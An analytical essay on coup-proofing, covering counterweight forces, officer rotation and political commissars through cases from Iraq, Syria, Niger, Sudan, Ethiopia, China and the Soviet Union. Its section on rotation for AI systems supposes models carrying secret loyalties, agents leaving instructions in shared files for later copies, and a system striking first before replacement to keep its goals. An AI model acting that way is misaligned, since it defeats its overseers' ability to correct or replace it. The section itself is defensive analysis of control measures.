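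Sudduth combined many indicators of officers' willingness and ability to stage a coup into a single estimate of coup risk, then tested statistically how coup-proofing changed with it. She found that leaders did less coup-proofing as the risk rose.

If Sudduth is right that rulers create counterweights when they are fairly safe, the bias in De Bruin's results may run in the opposite direction. Regimes with counterweights should then have fewer coup attempts even if the counterweights deterred nobody, so De Bruin's failure to find fewer attempts would be stronger evidence against deterrence. It would also be harder to attribute the attempts that follow the creation of a new force to danger that already existed. The argument is not conclusive, because Sudduth can estimate risk only from conditions that researchers can observe. A ruler who hears of a plot may create a militia in a year that looks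 safe in the data.

Plotters also wait for good odds, according to both Capozza and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper that counts 491 attempts and 245 successes. But they can't be very strict about this. If they waited for the 80 percent chance in the earlier example and judged it correctly, four fifths of attempts would succeed, rather than about half. Success rates also differ widely between countries. Plotters succeeded in nine of thirteen attempts in Haiti but in none of thirteen in Venezuela. Counterweights can't explain all of the Venezuelan failures, since President Hugo Chávez created his militia only after the failed attempt of 2002.

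Powell tried to account for plotters' choices with a selection model, which estimates the chance of an attempt and the chance of success together and allows unmeasured causes to influence both. Such models work best when researchers can find something that affects whether plotters act but not whether they win. That is difficult because plotters decide whether to act largely by judging whether they will win.

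### What a count of forces leaves out

Researchers also disagree about which events are coups. Powell and Thyne (2011) compare definitions from earlier studies. Some include only attempts by the regular armed forces, while others include attempts by any part of the state or by political elites in general. One includes the chief executive as a possible perpetrator. These choices could affect the results, because a palace guard that could stop a tank column may be of little use against a group of ministers. Albrecht and colleagues checked existing lists of coups against one another when they built a dataset covering all countries from 1950 to 2017.

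A harder problem is that counting forces doesn't measure how independent they are. De Bruin's data show whether a force has its own chain of command, but two forces with separate commanders may still recruit from the same families and train at the same academy. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* provides some of the missing information for the Middle East from 1946 to 2013 by estimating how much each ethnic group takes part in the officer corps and the lower ranks. If one group dominates both the army and the guard, the two forces may take the same side in a coup even though they are counted separately.

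*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides newer data on a different danger, disloyalty among security forces during campaigns against governments. These data could help test another possible drawback of counterbalancing that De Bruin describes in Good Authority. An army that has lost money and status to rival forces may be more willing to stand aside when mass protests threaten the ruler. If the rival forces have also done most of the repression, the army has less reason to fear a new government.

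De Bruin's data on security forces end in 2010, so they can't show how counterweights affected the recent coups in Africa. Individual cases differ. In Gabon in 2019, interior troops and the national gendarmerie were crucial in stopping a coup attempt, according to Jin. In Mali in 2020, soldiers captured President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and made him resign on television. According to Matthews, Mali's National Guard, whose duties included protecting political buildings, did nothing except guard foreign embassies.

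## Histories of counterweight forces that held, rebelled or started wars

Case histories come closer than a count of security forces to explaining why one guard fights for its ruler and another stands aside, because they record who commanded each force, where it was stationed and what its commander had to lose. The rulers of Iraq and Syria kept counterweight forces and held power for decades, though each nearly lost it. Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president it protected. In Sudan, a force that the president had built up as a counterweight helped remove him, then helped remove the government that followed, and then went to war with the army.

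### A security chief's plot in Iraq

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's director of internal security, tried to kill President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein. According to TIME's *Iraq*, a report from that summer, Kzar invited the defense minister, Hammad Shihab, and the interior minister, Saadoun Ghaidan, to see a new "research center" near Baghdad and took them prisoner there. He planned to ambush the president at Baghdad airport when Bakr returned from Eastern Europe.

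The ambush never took place. Officials waiting at the airport noticed that the ministers were missing and raised the alarm. Kzar fled toward Iran with 15 accomplices and the two hostages, and helicopters found the convoy three miles from the border. Kzar killed Shihab and wounded Ghaidan before his capture, and the regime soon executed him and 21 others. A Library of Congress handbook, Country Studies' *Status in National Life*, says Shihab happened to be inspecting border posts nearby. This is probably wrong, since TIME and Saddam describe him as Kzar's prisoner.

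Quinlivan calls Kzar the regime's "sole security chief" and thinks this advantage nearly made up for his poor organization and lack of political support. But Saddam himself counted three services: Military Intelligence, Intelligence, and Security. Kzar ran only Security. Saddam's count comes from a transcript, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein meeting the Revolutionary Command Council* (1982). The archive's date must be wrong, because Saddam speaks of the five years since the revolution of 1968, which puts the meeting in 1973.

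The division mattered at the airport. According to Saddam, the leadership had assigned the Intelligence Service to guard the route, the aircraft and the airport by chance, and could just as easily have chosen Kzar's men. This is believable, since claiming foresight would have flattered him more. The president's plane was also late, and an online biography, *Nadhim Kzar*, attributes the plot's failure to the delay. Either way, Kzar came close to having his own armed men around the president with a good reason to be there.

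The other services had already told the leadership about bombings and killings that Kzar had ordered without permission and then denied. The leadership put his conduct on the agenda of the National Security Council but left him in his post. Kzar later said he had felt the leadership wanted to cut him out. This fits Sudduth's argument that officers strike when they see a purge coming. Rival agencies can warn a ruler about a dangerous commander, but the warning may make things worse if the ruler lets the commander find out and then delays acting.

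Saddam also told his colleagues that Kzar could never have ruled, because if killing the leaders were enough to take power, any number of tank commanders could have done the same to Kzar. The regime put armed party members on the streets of Baghdad soon after it learned of the plot. Saddam had an interest in making the plot look hopeless, but Kzar does seem to have given little thought to how he would persuade the army to accept him.

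Iraq's security agencies multiplied after 1973, and the regime kept reshuffling them. The Military Security Service answered to no other agency and had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market with several sellers of security and one buyer, in which competition keeps the sellers loyal and active. The comparison seems apt, although competing agencies can also win favor by inventing plots.

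### A guard inside the guard

The agencies could discover a plot, but the regime needed loyal troops to stop other troops. The Republican Guard was already a small force in the capital before 1968. Saddam refilled it with members of the ruling Baath Party and, increasingly, with men from Tikrit, his hometown. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the guard was still a single large brigade, which was enough for its job of holding a few buildings in Baghdad. The regime sent it to the front only when the attack on Khorramshahr stalled, and even then returned one unit to the capital.

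The guard had about seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and party officials to discuss the danger that Iraq's defensive strategy would lose the war. They decided to turn the guard into an attacking force, and it grew to 28 brigades.

Saddam could not fill 28 brigades with people he trusted. Iraq had about 16 million inhabitants in 1987, so by Quinlivan's formula Saddam's tribe could supply roughly 2,300 men of the right age, fewer than a typical brigade needs. Tikrit and allied tribes could supply more, and the regime had been recruiting from the Jubbur, a large tribe, since 1982. To fill the remaining places, it drafted college students and transferred capable officers and soldiers from the army. The guard became better at fighting, but its soldiers no longer had the same personal ties to Saddam.

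Saddam dealt with this by keeping some guard units away from the war. The guard's Baghdad Division apparently stayed in or near the capital throughout the ground fighting of 1991. After the war he created the Special Republican Guard from battalions of the surviving guard divisions, and moved people between units so that the new force got the most reliable ones. Its task was to protect the center of the regime from everyone else, including the ordinary Republican Guard. By 1998 it had four brigades, while the ordinary guard had six divisions.

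This repeats the guardianship dilemma on a smaller scale, because a guard large enough to help win a war needed another guard to watch it. Adding layers reduces the number of people the ruler has to trust completely, but it can't remove the problem, because somebody always commands the innermost layer. We don't know whether the inner guard would have fought the outer one, since no such coup attempt tested this before American forces overthrew Saddam in 2003, so Iraq is better evidence of what Saddam feared than of what the layers achieved.

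### The Syrian standoff of 1984

In Syria the guards did confront one another. Hafez al-Asad created the Defense Companies to protect airfields and important buildings in and around Damascus, and gave command of them to his brother Rifaat. By 1982 the Defense Companies had four brigades, three of them armored, and received new T-72 tanks before the regular army did. TIME's *His Brother's Keeper* puts their strength at 15,000 troops and 280 tanks. Other troop estimates go as high as 55,000.

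American intelligence considered this force loyal. The CIA's assessment *Syria* (August 1983) calls Rifaat's troops the mainstay of Asad's defense against a coup and says that a single brigade from outside the city could no longer seize power, as single brigades often had in the 1950s. The CIA thought the main danger would come from Alawite factions in the military, but it saw "no obvious contender for power" and believed the brothers' disagreements were largely for show.

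Asad had a heart attack three months later. He named a committee to run the country and left out his brother Rifaat. New Lines' *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria* says he also formed a secret committee of military commanders. Rifaat's followers covered the president's portraits with pictures of Rifaat.

Ali Haydar's Special Forces, Shafiq Fayyad's Third Division and Adnan Makhluf's Republican Guard opposed the Defense Companies (Country Studies, *1982*, from the Library of Congress handbook on Syria). The Third Division belonged to the regular army, but Asad had stationed it near the capital under officers attached to him personally, and Syrians knew it as the "anti-coup" division.

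On the night of 26 February 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard took up positions in Damascus, where they faced Rifaat's Defense Companies for almost five weeks. Rifaat had the largest force in the city, and his opponents tried to reduce his advantage in tanks. According to the former vice president Abdul Halim Khaddam, in *When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a "legitimate heir"*, Military Intelligence smuggled anti-tank weapons from units outside the capital to the Republican Guard, and army divisions surrounded the Defense Companies from the outskirts. Khaddam was one of Rifaat's chief opponents, so he may exaggerate how well his side prepared.

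The Defense Companies also weakened from within. New Lines reports that the head of their security branch, Bahjat Suleiman, passed information to the president. Quinlivan adds that the sheikhs of the Murshidiyya, an Alawite community, reportedly told their followers to leave the force. A commander whose soldiers were AI systems that obeyed only him would not have lost troops this way.

On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into Damascus in force. Asad, who had largely recovered, put on his uniform and went to see him. He told his brother, "I am the regime," according to New Lines, and Rifaat backed down.

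Accounts differ on whether the crisis ended there. Many describe a standoff without casualties, but Country Studies reports skirmishes in February, with shots near the presidential palace, and a second attempt in May, when Asad fell ill again. It says Rifaat's men surrounded the broadcasting stations in Damascus, and a week of fighting in Latakia killed nine officers and about 200 soldiers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hafez Assad, back in control in Syria, takes measures to cut power* also says the situation threatened to get out of hand in late May, which suggests the March meeting settled less than the usual account implies.

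On 28 May a plane took Rifaat to Moscow. Asad sent Haydar and Fayyad there too, though they had defended him against Rifaat, and later transferred officers who had sided too aggressively with either camp. He made Rifaat a vice president with little power, reduced the Defense Companies to a regular army division and cut its soldiers' pay to the army's rate. Some of the more reliable Alawites moved to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

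The crisis supports Quinlivan's claim that parallel forces can prevent a rapid seizure of power. Rifaat could not take Damascus in one night because three separate commanders had troops close by. The counterweights produced only a deadlock, but it gave Asad time to recover. If he had died in February, Haydar and the others would have had no president to defend, and they might have fought one another for the succession.

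The commanders were Alawites like Rifaat and could have joined him. Zisser (1995), in *The Succession Struggle in Damascus*, argues that Asad had appointed these men and let them use their power to become rich. They had good reason to fear losing their positions and wealth under Rifaat. The whole Alawite elite also had reason to avoid a long battle, which could have ended the minority's rule. The commanders' loyalty had limits, though. Haydar criticized Asad, apparently out of frustration over his own stalled career, and Asad dismissed and arrested him in 1994.

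### The guard that removed Niger's president

President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger had no force like Haydar's close enough to save him. On 26 July 2023 soldiers of the presidential guard detained him in his palace in Niamey. General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded the guard since 2011 and owed his position to Bazoum's predecessor. Bazoum was reportedly about to replace Tchiani. Two years earlier the same guard had defeated a coup attempt just before Bazoum took office.

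The presidency at first announced that the army and the national guard were ready to attack the presidential guard if it did not give up, but they never attacked. The next day the army command declared its support for the coup and said it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between the forces. On 28 July Tchiani appeared on television as the country's new leader.

Niger's presidential guard already surrounded President Bazoum, so, unlike other plotters, it could capture him without first defeating anyone. The army had many more soldiers than the guard, but an attack on the palace might have killed Bazoum. Army commanders had to choose between risking that battle and making a deal with his captors.

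Outside forces did not restore President Bazoum either, although France had about 1,500 soldiers in Niger and French paratroopers had restored Gabon's president in 1964. The West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, threatened to use force if the junta did not reinstate Bazoum within a week, but it did not act when the deadline passed.

In Saudi Arabia, a small Royal Guard regiment within the army protects the ruler, while the much larger National Guard, a separate force, is positioned to block the army. Following plans from the 1970s, the regular army moved to military cities near the borders, and the National Guard's main garrisons went to Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, so rebel army units would have to get past the National Guard to reach the capital. The army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a region that the Saudi dynasty conquered, and the National Guard from tribes that fought for the dynasty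 during a revolt in 1929.

This arrangement makes it hard for either the soldiers nearest the king or those farthest away to take control alone, but it still depends on the National Guard's commanders. Quinlivan describes no attempt by the regular army to fight its way to Riyadh. The placement may have deterred one, or the officers may never have wanted to try.

### Sudan's counterweight becomes a rival army

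Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013 from the janjaweed, militias that had terrorized the western region of Darfur. He put Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, in command. The force initially reported to the intelligence service and later to the president. Bashir brought some of its units to the capital, Khartoum, to protect himself from his own army.

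This force had its own chain of command, combat experience and troops near the palace, which should have made it a strong counterweight. But in April 2019, after months of mass protests, Dagalo joined the army in removing Bashir. He became deputy to General Abdel-Fattah Burhan, who led the new military council. In October 2021 the two generals removed the civilian-led government they had agreed to share power with.

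Dagalo joined the coup and became one of the new rulers, which let him escape the threat that De Bruin thinks makes counterweights resist. A counterweight therefore has less reason to resist if the plotters can offer its commander a share of power and he believes they will keep their word.

Burhan and Dagalo's agreement broke down over a plan to return Sudan to civilian rule, which required the RSF to merge with the army. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, while Dagalo wanted ten, and they also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. In De Bruin's account, the threat of absorption leads counterweights to defeat coups, but in Sudan it helped to start a war.

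The RSF could fight a long war partly because it did not depend on the government for money. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) cites UN-commissioned experts who say the RSF has long funded its operations with gold from mines it controls. UN experts also describe the United Arab Emirates as a powerful ally of the RSF, though the Emirates deny giving it military aid. Quinlivan counts money among the measures that protect a ruler, but this works only while the ruler controls the payments. Bashir could not cut off Dagalo's income as easily as Asad cut the pay of the Defense Companies' soldiers.

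In late November 2026, the war was in its fourth year. It had driven about 13 million people from their homes and killed nearly 60,000, though aid groups warn that the true death toll could be much higher. The army had retaken Khartoum in 2025 and was advancing toward Darfur, where the RSF is based. *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) describes this advance as slow and reports small RSF gains in the southeast.

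RSF commanders were changing sides almost every week, often with hundreds of fighters, in return for an amnesty and places in the army. Cameron Hudson, a former American official, told the Associated Press that the RSF is vulnerable to such offers because money holds it together more than any political project does. One commander who left accused Dagalo of concentrating power among his relatives. Another defector, the head of counterintelligence, came from Dagalo's own tribe. Dagalo evidently has the same problem as the rulers he helped overthrow, since favoring relatives alienates other commanders and a shared tribe does not guarantee loyalty.

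### When a coup attempt becomes a civil war

Sudan is an extreme example of the rare but serious escalation that De Bruin links to armed counterweights. A coup usually ends quickly because most units accept whoever appears to be winning. But a force with its own commander, weapons and reasons to fear the new rulers may keep fighting after the plotters hold the palace.

The Strategy Bridge describes one of De Bruin's comparisons, between two coups in the Dominican Republic. In 1963 the armed forces removed President Juan Bosch without bloodshed. In 1965 officers who wanted Bosch back overthrew the government, and a civil war followed. The comparison is useful because the country's geography, wealth and colonial history were the same both times.

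In 1965, however, the rebels also gave weapons to civilians, which made it much harder for the opposing troops to end the fighting quickly. General Elías Wessin y Wessin, who commanded a separate force with tanks outside the capital, led the resistance to the rebels. He had also been a leader of the 1963 coup, so a powerful separate force was present both times. The main difference was that in 1965 it opposed the plotters. A counterweight can lead to civil war only if its commander chooses to fight and the other side does not give way.

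The 1984 crisis in Syria could also have led to war. Both sides had tanks in a crowded capital, and Asad's biographer Patrick Seale thought a battle there would have caused immeasurable destruction. A ruler may accept this risk because he would otherwise lose power and perhaps be killed, but the population may reasonably prefer a quick coup to a war like Sudan's. De Bruin concludes that counterbalancing may leave regimes less secure overall.

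### Why similar forces made different choices

The Defense Companies, Niger's presidential guard and the RSF were dangerous because they had troops close to the ruler, and that closeness did not make them loyal. The ruler was safer when another force, under a different commander, was also near enough to intervene. Asad had three such forces. Bazoum's army could have surrounded the palace, but its commanders were unwilling to attack.

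A separate command prevents the army's leaders from ordering the counterweight to stand aside, but it also gives the counterweight's commander a force he can use as he likes. Dagalo and Tchiani both had this independence. This arrangement protects a ruler only if the commander expects to do worse under somebody else.

The commanders' expectations explain more. Haydar had grown powerful under Asad and had little to gain from Rifaat. Tchiani apparently expected to lose his post if Bazoum stayed. Dagalo could keep his force and gain a share of power by abandoning Bashir, who already looked likely to fall. But such motives are easy to find after the fact. If Haydar had joined Rifaat, historians could have pointed to the career frustrations that later turned him against Asad. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to record what each commander stood to gain before knowing which side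 he took.

Chance also played a large part in several outcomes. A different guard assignment at Baghdad airport might have let Kzar kill the president, and a second heart attack in February 1984 might have ended Asad's rule. Because there are so few cases, one accident can make a weak arrangement look strong.

Niger and Sudan help to balance Quinlivan's choice of regimes that survived. Niger's presidential guard served under Tchiani for twelve years and defeated at least one coup attempt before it overthrew a president in July 2023, so whether it looks like a protection or a danger depends on the period studied. The two cases show that a well-placed force with its own command will not always defend its ruler, but they can't show how often such a force will rebel, because they are well known for their counterweights' rebellions.

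## Personnel records on officer rotation and duplicated command

General Tchiani had led Niger's presidential guard for twelve years when he turned it against the president. Rulers rotate officers to prevent such long commands, which give an officer time to choose his deputies, do favors for his soldiers and learn whom to trust with a secret.

Rotation also limits how long a plot can hold together. Suppose a plot needs three commanders who each serve 24 months, and the ruler spaces their transfers evenly. One of them then leaves every eight months. If a counterweight forces the plotters to recruit six commanders, one leaves every four months.

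The drawback of rotation is that strangers lead the units. If a new commander needs six months to get to know his officers, a unit whose commanders serve 24-month terms spends a quarter of its time under someone who is still learning. In a war, that can lose battles. Rotation may even help plotters, because an officer who has served in five garrisons can have friends in all of them.

### Moving people and dismissing them

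Much of the evidence on rotation concerns ministers and civilian officials, whose careers are easier to follow than those of officers. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) compares the cabinets of 402 autocratic rulers from year to year between 1967 and 2020. A reshuffled minister moves to another cabinet post, while a dismissed minister leaves the cabinet. The comparison controls for the ruler's age, national income, regime type, protests, recent failed coups and other factors.

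A ruler who reshuffled none of the cabinet had about a 12 percent chance of losing office in the following year, compared with 4 percent for one who reshuffled all of it. Dismissals had the opposite effect, raising the chance from 6.5 percent for a ruler who dismissed nobody to 23.5 percent for one who dismissed everybody. Few rulers go to either extreme, but the same estimates imply that reshuffling an additional fifth of the cabinet lowers the odds of losing office by about 25 percent and dismissing an additional fifth raises them by about 38 percent.

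Baturo and Olar think reshuffled ministers stay loyal because they expect to keep their rank. Eight men headed the Belarusian security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, and President Alexander Lukashenko gave the others posts such as ambassador or head of a state company. In Angola, by contrast, President Agostinho Neto dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but left him in the party's top ranks. Alves had six months to organize a coup attempt, which failed only because Cuban troops intervened.

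Reshuffles had no significant effect on coup attempts, while dismissals made them about 4.5 percentage points more likely. So rotation seems to help rulers last without clearly deterring coups. The effect might be larger for officers than for ministers, because a general who leaves a tank brigade loses the means to stage a coup, which ministers seldom have.

The paper's counting method could also exaggerate the benefit. A minister who leaves the cabinet and later returns counts as reshuffled, and rulers who last longer have more time to bring people back. Baturo and Olar report that their main findings hold when they count every departure as a dismissal.

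Hazell (2025), in *Shuffling to co-opt*, finds no link between officials' performance and their rotation in Kazakhstan. Hazell argues that rotation there disrupts networks while reassuring most officials that they will keep their seniority.

### Outsiders in Haile Selassie's government

In 1960 the commander of Ethiopia's Imperial Guard, Mengistu Neway, helped lead a coup attempt against Emperor Haile Selassie. The emperor had sponsored the careers of the main plotters, so after they failed he could not tell who else might have sympathized with them. The political scientist Josef Woldense calls these unknown sympathizers the "invisible enemy".

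For *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (2022), Woldense collected the appointments of middle- and high-ranking Ethiopian officials over 34 years and compared those made after a failed coup attempt with the rest. In *After Guinea-Bissau's failed coup attempt, expect the government to reshuffle political elites* (Good Authority, 2022), he reports that the emperor responded by moving officials from distant provinces and embassies into the central ministries on a larger scale than at any other time. He found no mass purge. One provincial governor became vice minister of information, and an obscure diplomat became a commissioner and eventually a close adviser.

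Woldense argues that these outsiders were useful because they had no ties to the cliques in the capital and so could watch and obstruct possible plotters. This is plausible, but the plotters had also killed about fifteen senior officials they held hostage, and the emperor had to fill those posts. The vacancies could explain part of the influx, though not why he recruited so far from the capital.

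The data cover one emperor and one failed coup, and outsiders don't remain outsiders for long. Haile Selassie kept his throne for almost fourteen years after that coup, until a military committee called the Derg overthrew him on 12 September 1974 (Bekele, 2024, *How does Ethiopia remember Haile Selassie?*). The Derg's members were majors and soldiers of lower rank, whom a reshuffle of senior officials would hardly have affected.

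### Promotions in China's army

The emperor in Woldense's study wanted people without ties to one another, but rulers also look for officers who have ties to the ruler. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) measures how much such ties matter in China. His data cover more than 10,000 appointments of 1,231 senior officers, and most of the analysis concerns 674 who served after Mao Zedong's death.

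An officer counts as tied to a leader if both served in the same military region or office at the same time. Xi Jinping formed such ties as a provincial official. In 2000, when Fujian province planned to halve its government workforce, Xi promised that no one would be cut from its defense forces.

Officers with a tie were 19 percentage points more likely to join the Communist Party's Central Committee, which roughly doubled their chances. Military or university education added 13 points, and combat experience added 31. When Mattingly controlled for age, background and other factors, these figures fell to 15 points for a tie, 9 for education and 24 for combat experience. So the leaders rewarded both loyalty and skill.

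The balance between political ties and combat experience seemed to shift with the type of threat. Among generals on the Central Committee, 39 percent had a tie to a leader around the party congresses of 1987 and 2012, when the leadership was split, compared with 21 percent at other times. The share with combat experience in Vietnam rose from 6 to 23 percent around the 1997 congress, during tension with the United States over Taiwan.

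Two congresses are weak evidence for a claim about domestic threats, especially since Xi took power at one of them and may have promoted his associates for that reason alone. Jetter and Swasito (2024) reproduced Mattingly's results in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, but the finding about domestic threats did not hold when they measured the threats with another source. In *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, Mattingly questions the quality of that source and argues that identifying such threats takes detailed knowledge of the country, though he agrees that they are hard to measure.

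A career tie may not indicate loyalty. *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly's later Wilson Center study of more than 12,000 appointments, finds that a career tie to one of the generals on the Central Military Commission strongly predicted promotion under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Officers were paying these generals to promote them. Such networks mattered much less under Xi.

### Trusted officers in Brazil

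President João Goulart of Brazil put trusted officers in the most important commands and left suspected plotters without troops. His chief military aide, General Argemiro de Assis Brasil, assured him that this "military apparatus" would protect him. By the end of March 1964, loyal generals appeared to hold the key posts, especially in Rio de Janeiro, where the First Army was based.

The coup began on 31 March and succeeded within days. General Amaury Kruel, a personal friend of Goulart, joined it with the Second Army in São Paulo, and General Joaquim Justino Alves Bastos brought in the Fourth Army in Recife. Both had been in touch with the plotters beforehand but waited to see which side was winning. The commander in Rio sent troops against the rebels, then gave up when his forces began to disintegrate.

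Goulart's appointments helped create this danger. He had denied promotion to most of the generals who joined the coup, and officers resented his habit of sending critics to remote garrisons. He concentrated reliable men in Rio, which left weaker ones in charge elsewhere. He also replaced his war minister so often, partly over disagreements, that he lost a source of honest information about the army's mood. Meanwhile, the plotters recruited captains, majors and colonels. The generals above them may have been loyal but could not make them fight.

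### Soviet commissars and the power to stop an order

A ruler who is unsure of a commander's loyalty can appoint someone to oversee him. In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed former imperial officers to lead the new Red Army but feared these officers would change sides, so they attached a political commissar to each commander and required the commissar's signature on orders.

Leon Trotsky's instructions of April 1918 allowed a commissar to hold up an operational order only if he had good grounds to think its motive was counter-revolutionary. If he merely thought a military order unwise, he had to let it through and report his objection to the next level up. In practice, a nervous commissar could easily mistake an unwise order for a counter-revolutionary one.

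The Soviet leadership dropped and restored this system twice:

- From 1925 it moved gradually to single command, as more commanders were party members whom it trusted.
- In May 1937 it restored the commissars' authority while Stalin was purging the officer corps.
- In August 1940 it returned to single command after the army's poor performance against Finland.
- In July 1941 it brought the commissars back, less than four weeks after Germany invaded, because it feared collapse and surrender.
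- In October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, it restored single command again. Political officers stayed on as the commanders' deputies.

Mattingly expects foreign threats to make rulers favor skill over loyalty. The decisions of 1940 and 1942 fit this, but in 1941 the worst foreign threat in Soviet history had the opposite effect at first, because defeat made Stalin doubt his officers' loyalty.

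China's army still pairs commanders with commissars, and party committees share responsibility for major decisions. In an emergency the commander may decide alone, and the committee reviews the decision later. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, Xi has probably lost trust in senior political officers because they managed personnel badly and failed to correct old abuses. If so, he now needs a way to supervise the political officers as well as the commanders.

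### Separate lines to the ruler in Syria and Iraq

The Syrian and Iraqi security services gave their rulers information that bypassed the army. Quinlivan lists nine Syrian agencies, including two military forces with security duties. Hafez al-Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates, and perhaps only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him. The others could warn him of a plot only if he happened to call or if they found someone to pass on the message.

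Iraq's Military Security Service could warn Saddam Hussein that a brigade was preparing to move, whereas a commissar with the right to countersign orders could refuse to let it move.

Reporting does not delay an order, but the ruler has to receive the warning, believe it and respond before the plotters finish, and he may have only a few hours. Blocking slows every order, including those the ruler urgently needs. If an order passes through five levels and a commissar takes ten minutes to approve it at each, it arrives 50 minutes late. If each commissar is also unreachable 5 percent of the time, about 23 percent of orders get stuck.

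Inaction has different effects under the two arrangements. Quinlivan points out that an army threatens a regime by acting against it, but a security service can bring the regime down just by neglecting its work. An informer who stays silent therefore helps the plotters, while a commissar who withholds his signature hinders them, provided that the soldiers refuse orders without it. Since many officers in a coup wait to see who wins, this is a strong argument for blocking, despite the delay.

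Neither arrangement helps if the people who run the second channel are part of the plot. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, which was supposed to warn of disloyalty in the army, helped lead the coup attempt against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Baturo and Olar write that the KGB head and the prime minister had learned they were about to lose their posts.

### What rotation could mean for AI systems

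An officer who moves to a new post keeps his memories, skills and loyalties but loses his soldiers. The operator of an AI agent can change its task, stored memory and underlying model separately, and each change protects against a different threat.

Moving an agent to another task changes which files, networks and people it can reach. But if a second copy of the same model takes over the old task, it has the same skills and dispositions. It can also continue its predecessor's plans if it reads the same notes. The move therefore causes little disruption, because nobody has to get used to a new commander, but it also does little to break up a plot.

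Clearing an agent's stored memory removes what it has recorded, including useful knowledge of the job and any arrangement with other agents. An agent that can write to shared files might leave instructions there for later copies, so the operator would have to check those files too. A secret loyalty would survive, because training puts it in the model rather than in its notes.

Replacing the model could remove a secret loyalty, but a new version from the same developer might inherit it through shared training data or a shared base model. Replacement also takes the most effort, since the operator has to test the new system and adapt the work to it. Sudduth's warning about purges might also apply here, because a system that wanted to preserve its goals and knew when it would be replaced would have a reason to act first.

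The nearest equivalent to Haile Selassie's outsiders is an AI model from a different lineage, which might detect something odd in the work it takes over. Banks similarly require employees to take two weeks of leave so that whoever fills in can discover any fraud.

The human record applies more directly to the people who administer AI systems. An administrator who controls thousands of obedient agents for years could give them hidden instructions, and rotation would give a successor a chance to find them. But Goulart had loyal generals and still lost the support of the captains and colonels below them. A government that rotated only the heads of its AI programs could make the same mistake with the technicians who have the passwords.

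## Battlefield comparisons of what coup-proofing costs

Just before the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973, Egypt and Syria received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt put its T-62s in new brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack in the Sinai. Syria put its T-62s in the Republican Guard and two armored divisions, and held them all back while three infantry divisions made the first assault with older equipment.

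Quinlivan uses this comparison to show how coup-proofing can waste good weapons. Syria's first assault had surprise and a careful plan but lacked the best tanks, which the Syrians committed later in desperate attempts to break through. On the third day the Republican Guard apparently lost much of its T-62 force when two battalions attacked alone in a battle the Syrians were fighting with whole divisions. The Israelis called the guard's performance "very mediocre".

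Syria may also have had a military reason for its choice. Its commanders wanted a strong reserve to exploit any breakthrough, which is a common plan. But when Syria modernized again after 1973, the forces around Damascus got new tanks first, which suggests the regime's safety mattered too. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, routinely gives its regular frontline troops the best equipment it has. Parallel forces therefore don't have to delay the army's modernization, though avoiding a delay may be easier for a country that can afford to equip both well.

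### Good units in a badly coordinated army

Quinlivan thinks that parallel forces may have better units than the regular army, because they have newer weapons and their higher pay keeps soldiers in service long enough to benefit from training. Their weakness is in fighting alongside the army. The two can cooperate if they have time to plan and the ruler trusts their commanders, but their separate chains of command make it hard to improvise together.

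The Republican Guard carried out Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. In a 1996 interview, Nizar al-Khazraji, Iraq's chief of staff at the time, said the guard had done so without his knowledge. His account is plausible because the guard bypassed the normal chain of command, though he had an obvious reason to distance himself from a disastrous war. The secrecy did little harm during the invasion, which succeeded within days. It probably did more harm afterwards, when the regular army had to help defend a conquest that its chief of staff had not planned.

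### Two pairs of armies

The most detailed evidence comes from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge. Her book *The Dictator's Army* compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, as does her earlier thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011). The thesis looks at how each regime handled promotion, training, command and information, then at how its troops fought.

In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Talmadge (2016) explains why a ruler who fears a coup might deliberately weaken an army in all four areas. Officers who win battles gain followers who might help them overthrow the ruler. Training exercises give plotters an excuse to move troops, as they did in Gabon in 1964. A commander who can act without permission can turn his unit against the government before anyone notices, and officers who share battlefield reports can share plans for a coup.

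Talmadge finds that coup-proofing regimes often obstruct military skill, which contradicts Quinlivan's view that they encourage it. Both could be partly right, since a regime can teach officers a great deal at a staff college and still forbid them to practice with live ammunition near the capital.

Talmadge judges how well troops fought by whether units held together under attack, used their weapons competently, and could combine infantry, tanks and artillery in large operations. She avoids relying on casualty counts because an army can have few casualties either by fighting skillfully or by surrendering.

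North and South Vietnam had populations of the same size and almost identical levels of economic development, and the South also received enormous American aid. Talmadge examines major ground battles where American forces played little or no part. South Vietnam's leaders generally adopted coup-proofing practices, and their army fought worse than the North's. The exception was the South's 1st Division, which they managed more like an army meant for war and which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units.

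The 1st Division is strong evidence because it belonged to the same army and society as the divisions that fought badly. However, South Vietnam's leaders did not choose it at random. They may have relaxed their controls there because it already had capable officers whom they trusted.

### Iraq before and after Saddam relaxed his controls

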